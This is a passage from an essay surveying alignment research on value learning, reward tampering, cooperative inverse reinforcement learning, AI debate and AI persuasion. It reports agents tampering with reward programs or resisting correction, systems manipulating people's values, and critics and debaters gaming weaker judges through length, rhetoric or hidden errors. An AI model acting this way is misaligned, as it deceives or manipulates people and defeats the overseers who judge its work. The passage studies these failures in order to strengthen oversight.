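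The theorem applies to the chess process too, so some uninfluenceable process leads an agent to swap its goals and lose on purpose. In that process, the correct goal depends on how the coin would land with and without the swap. The agent can't change this fact, but nobody would choose it as the basis for a goal. A rule that makes the child a banker if it rained on the day they were born is also uninfluenceable. Being uninfluenceable protects a learning process from the learner, but it doesn't make the process track what people value.

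### Asking what would have happened

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on a hypothetical. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If they tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the goal itself. They could instead tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

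The general construction starts with a default policy, such as doing nothing. In each possible environment, this policy would lead to certain histories, and the original learning process would learn a goal from them. The agent is given that goal no matter how it actually behaves, and it uses its observations only to estimate which goal that is.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, with money north of the agent and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal. The father stands one square away and the mother two squares away in the opposite direction. Each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives each goal half weight if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to visit the mother, so her answer determines its goal.

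| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Score by its own goal | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
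| They will agree, on either career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only a spoken answer changes its goal. More worryingly, the agent in the second row knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it avoids both and takes the money, which still counts for half of 10.

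The scores depend on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the standard agent in the third row would have done everything right. The experiment shows how the counterfactual agent avoids pointless questions and wilful ignorance, but it can't show that the default policy reveals the right goal. People have to choose that policy, and choosing which parent the child visits by default is part of deciding what the child should value.

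Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal beforehand. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that an optimiser cannot reinterpret to its advantage.

### Protecting the reward

A system might also tamper with the mechanism that turns people's feedback into reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares designs that remove the incentive to do this. In its example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially scores rocks higher. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it.

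| Design | How the agent scores a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | By whatever program will be running at each step | Makes the program reward rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes of goal | By the present program | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes of goal | By the present program, as if it would go on using it | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
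| Direct learning | By the user's intended goal, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user early, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | By the program that would exist if it had simply gone to the user and stayed there | Gathers diamonds |

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function lacks the most obvious reason to tamper with that function. Rewriting it so that everything earns the maximum reward would score well under the new function, but the agent compares plans using the current one. However, an agent that foresees a change to its reward function has a reason to prevent the change, even when it is a correction. An agent that ignores such changes when planning lacks this reason, so the user can still correct it.

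Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams. If no causal path runs from the agent's action through the reward program to the score it is maximising, the agent cannot raise that score by changing the program. This holds however capable the agent is, provided the diagram is right. For example, the diagram is right only if the program affects the world solely through the agent's own actions. If other parties could read the program, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

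Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the agent with a motive to gather information. A direct-learning agent gains nothing by making the user give a false answer, but it may gain by getting a true answer sooner. Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a possible result.

Tampering with the inputs to the reward program needs a different remedy. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its camera with pictures of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from the camera image, since an agent that pastes up a picture can still know where the diamonds are. The reward program then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and nobody could reliably train the SmartVault's reporter to do that.

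Another option is to decouple the feedback from the action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) compares agents that ask for approval of the action they are taking with agents that ask about a separately chosen action. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering makes the next rating 10 whichever action the agent asks about. If an agent tries both equally often and asks about the action it is taking, tampering averages 10 and the honest action averages 1. If it chooses the action to ask about independently, the inflated ratings go to both actions equally often. The honest action then averages 5.5, which is higher than the average of 5 for tampering.

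This works because the tampering inflates every rating by roughly the same amount. If tampering raised only its own rating, to 10, it would average 5 and honesty 1, even with independent questions. Influencing a person can easily have this effect. For example, once Bob is converted, he approves of conspiracy theories and objects to being left alone.

### Treating behaviour as evidence

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known design in which the system never treats feedback as the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. The paper turns this into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on a fixed number θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them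 as it watches the human act.

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects the human to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the human makes two staples, the robot's average estimate of θ falls to 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

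The robot can't raise the value of staples by persuading the human to make them, because their value depends on θ and the human's choice is only evidence about θ. In the terms used above, the goal is a fact about the environment, and Everitt and colleagues classify the game as direct learning.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1. But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while making one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. The human therefore does better by making one of each, giving up 0.02 at first so that the robot makes the more valuable batch. A robot that assumed people always take the action with the highest immediate reward would misread someone who was trying to teach it.

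The robot's conclusions therefore depend on its model of how the human chooses. Suppose the robot has hidden the wire for the paperclips, and a human with a θ of 0.9 makes two staples because she can't make anything else. A robot whose model includes the missing wire learns nothing about θ from this choice. A robot whose model omits it still estimates θ at 1/6 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 9, whereas 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The robot corrupted its own evidence by hiding the wire, even though it had no motive to mislead itself.

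Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this model in a simulated navigation task where the robot had to learn which places the human valued. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfect behaviour it couldn't distinguish between the many sets of values that would have led to the same path.

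*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve the game and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. But the robot still needs an account of how the human's choices depend on θ. According to Everitt and colleagues, it cannot learn this account from data within the model because it never observes θ or the true rewards, so the designer has to supply it.

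### The same behaviour, different values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows why the account cannot be learned from human behaviour alone, however large the record. The paper describes a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, π = *p(R)*, which is what they would do in every situation.

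For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. A person who makes staples might be rational and prefer staples. They might also prefer paperclips and always choose the worse option by their own standard, or have no preference and make staples out of habit. If each explanation fits everything the person would ever do, the system cannot tell them apart by observation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows the policy perfectly, so more data would not help it.

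The system's regret, which is the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the system's policy earns, can be large. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

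- a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the values are, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative

A program for any of these pairs is only slightly longer than a program for the person's behaviour. A correct pair cannot be much simpler, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces that behaviour.

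A sensible account of the person is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is longer, and present this as a conjecture. But they prove that reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible account gives another account of similar length that predicts the same behaviour. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, even if the sensible account is short.

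The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could divide a short description of the universe between the two in equally absurd ways. This does little harm in physics, because every division makes the same predictions. But a system that acts on *R* would make staples under one explanation and paperclips under another, even though both predict the same human behaviour.

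Looking inside the person could supply some of the missing evidence. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps that led to it are different. But to use this evidence, an observer has to know which process in Alice's brain is an estimate and which is a desire, and the processes are not labelled.

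### An incentive to change people returns

Uninfluenceable learning is meant to remove a system's incentive to steer what it learns, but uncertainty about how to explain a person's behaviour can bring that incentive back. Suppose a system could manipulate someone into pursuing a new goal. One explanation is that the person is rational throughout and now values the new goal. Another is that their values have not changed and the manipulation has overridden them. Both explanations fit everything the person does before and after the manipulation.

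Suppose the system gives the first explanation only a 1% chance. If it leaves the person alone, they score 0.500 by their original values. It can instead give them a goal so easy that they score 1 by that goal and still score 0.499 by their original values. The expected value of manipulating them is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, so the system manipulates them.

The goal here is uncertain, but the system cannot influence it. Whether values acquired through manipulation count is a fixed fact, and the system exploits the small chance that they do. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a person is not fully rational, the system gains by overriding their behaviour even when it is certain of their original values, because it can make them pursue those values more effectively. A system that cannot steer its learning rule may therefore still be able to steer people.

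### How much designers have to assume

A normative assumption is a premise about which parts of human behaviour express values and which are mistakes. Designers have to supply these premises because they cannot be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong argued in 2014 that inspection needs criteria that already include a good solution to the problem of value. An uninfluenceable rule has a similar requirement, since it needs an account of how facts about the world determine values. If that account is wrong, a system that follows the rule correctly will still pursue the wrong thing.

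The account may still be much smaller than a full description of what is good. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let a system infer the rest. For example, designers might assume that people choose what they prefer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. A system that starts with no idea whether someone prefers staples or paperclips would then be 99.9% sure that they prefer staples after seeing them choose staples three times. The assumption contains nothing specific to staples, but it rules out the perverse and indifferent explanations, so the system can infer the preference from the choices.

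The same assumption would make the system 99.9% sure, after three purchases, that a smoker who wants to quit prefers to go on smoking, and each further purchase would make it more confident. More data corrects for random mistakes, but if the system makes the wrong assumption about a systematic mistake, more data strengthens the conclusion it draws from that assumption. The designers would need another premise, perhaps that what people say about their habits when calm counts for more than what they buy.

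*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives varied examples of these premises. Some are so obvious that people rarely state them, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others rank values, such as by putting moral convictions above matters of taste, or describe how a person would like to improve, perhaps by losing unconscious prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, and they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them.

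This makes the learning process modifiable while it runs, and so almost certainly riggable. Until the revisions are complete, the system pursues a partly wrong goal and may have a reason to prevent the next correction. By learning to separate values from biases, it also learns about the biases in detail. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender whose goal was to get users to watch its daily choice to the end. When it fully knew their preferences and weaknesses, it succeeded about 77% of the time and left them about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A recommender that always picked the video each user would most enjoy succeeded only 46% of the time but left them about 3 points better off.

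The best evidence that modest assumptions can work is that people understand each other. They routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that people cannot have learned this from behaviour alone, so they must already share some normative assumptions. If de Font-Reaulx is right that human values have a rational structure, a system could learn more about those values from fewer such assumptions.

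However, people make these judgements mostly about ordinary behaviour, and they seldom act on them as forcefully as a strong optimiser would. Small errors can matter much more when a strong optimiser acts on them. People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some participants in the experiment changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Developers who wanted to copy people's assumptions would have to decide whose to copy, and whether to copy them before or after people had heard such arguments.

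## Strengthening the inspector with AI help

People who change their minds after hearing an argument may end up closer to the truth. If AI systems supplied the arguments, an inspector could become a better judge as the systems became more capable. Armstrong's conclusion depends on the search being more powerful than its inspector. An inspector who kept pace with the search could work out the answer with help, so the criteria would not need to contain the answer in advance.

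### Splitting a judgement into parts

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes. The improved system can answer the parts of a harder question, and the process repeats. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this with factored cognition, in which a person breaks a task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time.

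The official who inspects the hospital plan could ask separately which patients would get treatment sooner, what the staff would have to do differently, and how many people would register. Each answer is easier to check than the whole plan, but small errors add up. If the conclusion depends on 100 small judgements, and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 100 are right only 37% of the time.

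The method also depends on somebody thinking to ask about registration. Irving and colleagues note that the decisive question might be too hard for any human to find, and suggest training a system to look for it.

### Letting two systems argue

In debate, two AI agents inspect each other's answers to a question. Each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Both agents can be copies of the same system, which improves by playing against itself. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

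Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the agents thought most decisive, not every consideration about both places. In the hospital case, an agent that recommended the bad plan would lose to an opponent who mentioned registration, even if the official had never thought of it.

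All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present that as a claim to test, but they also prove a theorem about what debate could achieve under ideal conditions.

They replace the judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one agent offers evidence and *H* checks it, the method can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them. With two agents taking turns, Alice wins if

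there is an *x₀* such that for every *x₁* there is an *x₂* such that … *H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)* = 1

where *q* is the question, Alice chooses *x₀*, *x₂* and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

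Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2³⁰, which is just over a billion. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 30 rounds they reach a single number. The judge has to check some additions and whether that number is prime, instead of examining a billion numbers.

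### One mistake in a billion

The theorem assumes that the judge is limited but never wrong, and that the agents have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call the result an analogy.

In the prime-counting debate, a single error by the judge can let the dishonest debater win. Suppose the judge mistakes one composite number for a prime. Alice can claim one prime too many and, every time she splits a range, put the extra prime in the half that contains this number. Bob has to dispute that half each time, so the debate ends at the one number in a billion that the judge gets wrong, and Alice wins. Debate lets a limited judge settle enormous questions by quickly narrowing them to a decisive detail, and a dishonest debater can use the same process to reach a detail the judge gets wrong.

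Irving and colleagues worried most about people who accept arguments because they already believe the conclusion. They suggested using several judges, choosing better ones, or training them. Their only experiment avoided the problem by using a simple image classifier as the judge. Two programs revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, each trying to get the classifier to accept its answer. With six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misrepresent them.

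### Errors that nobody can find

A debater can also fail to refute a lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI can check but too long to write out in a form people can check. Debaters therefore break the argument into parts and examine only one line of it, as Alice and Bob do with the primes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters could exploit this because they could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might also limit amplification.

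Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime. As proof, she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which. If he guesses, he has a 10% chance of picking the range that contains a factor, and Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in 100,000.

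The judge can't just take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true and estimates how they depend on each other. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to how far off Bob's probability is. The debate continues with the chosen subclaim until it reaches a question simple enough for a human judge to settle.

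In the example, Bob can say that *x* has no chance of being prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each therefore has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. An error that neither of them can find now counts against the debater who made the argument.

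Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce probabilities that she cannot tell apart from the truth, using a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim, so each step of Alice's arguments must have only a few subclaims.

This rule makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct argument with ten necessary steps. A dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one step is false, giving each step a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice knows that every step is true, but she can only show that his estimate for each step is off by 0.1.

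The theorem therefore uses a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Alice's ten-step argument has a ρ of 10. In the paper's example of a more stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be mistaken before the majority was lost, so ρ is 4. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. At a depth of 3, this is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for arguments like the ten-step one. Smaller rewards make it harder for training to favour honesty.

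The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a faulty definition of stability in the first preprint's main theorem. The protocol rejects a true answer if no sufficiently stable argument supports it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain claims.

In Armstrong's problem, the claim that a future contains no hidden atrocity resembles the claim that *x* has no factors, because a single exception would make either claim false. An honest system could struggle to win approval for a good future unless it had evidence that didn't require checking every part. The protocol also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, so it solves a problem about what debaters can find but does not correct the judge's mistakes.

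### Judges who can see all the evidence

Early experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and debate helped weaker judges answer questions about it. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when judges could read the passage too, so part of the gain seems to have come from judges seeing quotations. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

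Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

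| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

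In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of why some succeeded as a hypothesis.

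If they are right, a judge needs some independent ability to check claims before a stronger critic becomes useful. A critic can point to an input on which a program fails, and a weak judge can work through that input to confirm the failure. It is less clear what a critic could point to in a future nobody has lived through.

### Human judges

The largest recent test with people gives debate some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that most of the public has never heard of. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

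Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The comparison is not quite even, because the debate group started below chance. If the debates had only made people doubt their first answers and guess, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, so only the further 7.6 points are evidence that debate led people to the truth. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

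Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but this could be due to chance.

These debaters were not trained to win. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an optimiser's influence by giving one side slanted rhetoric. Its 369 participants read debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which both sides worked from the same evidence. On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, which is a mild form of the selection that training would apply. In real training, both sides could learn such rhetoric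 and its effects might partly cancel out, but a debater would then have to be good at rhetoric as well as right.

Using more judges helps if they make different mistakes. When three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of group judging significantly improved the AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small language models that checked whether answers were correct. The best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. An optimiser that learned to fool one of them would probably fool the panel.

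### Training against an assisted judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Armstrong's question. It trained a system against a judge on mathematics problems and measured whether a critic kept the judge reliable. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters.) The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems alone. The system in training was a stronger model that played both solver and critic. Eight votes from the judge decided the reward, so if six accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

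Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Adding a critic let the judge distinguish right from wrong solutions for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. It also raised the peak slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate made up for this.

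These results are encouraging because the judge was worse at mathematics than the system it supervised and still resisted it. But Kenton and colleagues got them only after limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more, exploited the judge's preference for length, and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

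A critic that wins slightly too often, on problems whose answers nobody knows, would be much harder to detect than one that wins almost every time.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Experiments without an opposing AI show more clearly how much an inspector needs one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, the humans were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

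Across the experiments on political issues, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. Limiting the AI to the debaters' speed and reply length had a much larger effect. The AI normally replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that its advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster.

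The study measured changes in attitude, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so the result doesn't show that AI persuades people of falsehoods more easily than truths. It does suggest that a human critic would struggle to protect an inspector from a persuasive AI. Length limits like those Kenton and colleagues gave their critic might reduce an AI's advantage, but they also shorten honest explanations, which may need to be long when a plan is complicated.

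### Checking facts and checking values

The debates in these experiments were about factual questions. Irving and colleagues had anticipated that someone might trust debate to tell a cat from a dog but not to settle a complex moral question, and they asked for experiments with judges who start from mistaken moral views.

A factual debate can end with evidence that neither side can change, such as a pixel, a quotation or an input that makes a program fail, but a debate about values eventually has to appeal to the judge's own reaction, and an agent can win by changing that reaction. For example, natural Bob and influenced Bob would give opposite verdicts on the same debate about conspiracy theories, and the transcript wouldn't show which verdict was correct.

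Yet a judge's values are often the reliable part of an inspection. Anyone who discovered the suffering in Armstrong's siren world would reject that world, but the suffering is hard to discover. Facts are easier to check than values when someone can produce the facts, but they may be much harder to check when an optimiser has hidden them. An opposing AI helps most when the hidden thing is obviously bad once the judge sees it.

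### The indescribable hellworld

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), Armstrong asked whether a future could be terrible in a way that no honest explanation could make people see. If such futures are possible, an inspector could approve one even after hearing the best possible explanation, and no method that relies on a judge's verdict would prevent it. Otherwise, an inspector with an honest adviser and enough time could in principle recognise every terrible future.

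Armstrong at first thought they must be possible, because people can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and far fewer without their values changing. There is no reason to suppose the worlds beyond this limit are all good. When a reader questioned how much values would change, the reply was to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture.

Armstrong then argued that a trustworthy AI could at least summarise what was wrong with a hellworld. A world is a hellworld only if it violates human values, and those values must be derived from people by some procedure, such as finding the values they hold most consistently or working out what they would want after reflection. The AI could name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced it. If it couldn't do this, he found it hard to see in what sense the world violated human values at all.

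Readers were less sure. One compared such worlds to mathematical statements that are true but have no proof, and to art that a person knows is bad but can't say why. Armstrong answered that this was what he feared.

The philosophical question behind the exchange is older than AI. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether some truths are beyond what creatures like us can think or say. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, imagines a squirrel on the window sill of the unemployment office in Athens, surrounded by facts it cannot represent. Facts that people cannot represent might be just as common around us.

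Most facts that can't be explained to a squirrel don't matter to it, and one that did, such as a plan to demolish the building, would eventually affect it in ways it could feel. This supports Armstrong's argument for harm to people themselves, but the argument is weaker for harm to others. People care about suffering in minds unlike their own, and a future could contain minds whose suffering humans couldn't recognise from any description.

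Even if Armstrong is right that every hellworld has a summary, it may not help in a debate. An inspector who reads the summary is told that a world is bad but can't see the badness for themselves. Two debaters could give opposite summaries, each appealing to a value that the judge would supposedly hold after long reflection, and the judge couldn't tell which was honest. The summary helps only someone who already trusts the AI giving it. Armstrong was very sceptical about building such an AI, and thought that anyone who managed it would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI friendly.

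### What a good explanation requires

An AI trying to explain a future honestly still has to decide what to mention. It could truthfully describe the hospital plan through budgets, staff rotas or the experiences of individual patients, but the official would understand the plan only if the AI chose the facts relevant to what the official cares about.

Charlie Steiner makes a similar point in *Goodhart: Endgame* (2021) about tools that translate an AI's knowledge into human terms, including those for eliciting latent knowledge. He argues that to translate well, such a tool has to learn how people want things explained to them, which raises many of the same problems as learning their values. If so, people can't use explanations to correct a system that knows nothing about what they value, because the system needs some of that knowledge to explain anything.

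Debate weakens this objection. An agent that leaves out something important gives its opponent a way to win, so the system doesn't need to know in advance everything that matters to the judge. The knowledge required may also be modest. Doctors explain treatments well enough for patients to choose between them without a complete account of any patient's values. But a debater wins by persuading the judge, so a strong debater will learn which points are persuasive, whether or not they are important.

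Steiner doesn't believe that people have one set of true values that an explanation could uncover. In ordinary situations, the different models that fit a person mostly agree about what the person wants. In very strange situations the models disagree, and he thinks the idea of human preferences then breaks down. He therefore denies that such situations include an indescribably good world, and he would not trust his own evaluation of a situation that someone had chosen to make him misjudge it. He would want an AI that could recognise and avoid such situations.

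## Limiting how hard the criteria are pressed

A system can avoid most situations that would mislead its inspector, even without recognising them, if they are rare and it doesn't search hard enough to find them. Armstrong himself proposed this fix in 2014. He thought people could keep their imperfect inspection criteria if they put less pressure on those criteria.

### Taking something acceptable

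Satisficing means settling for any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In Armstrong's version, people decide what counts as an acceptable future and then choose at random among those that qualify. Siren worlds qualify too, but their extreme scores don't make them more likely to be chosen, and he expected ordinary acceptable futures to greatly outnumber them.

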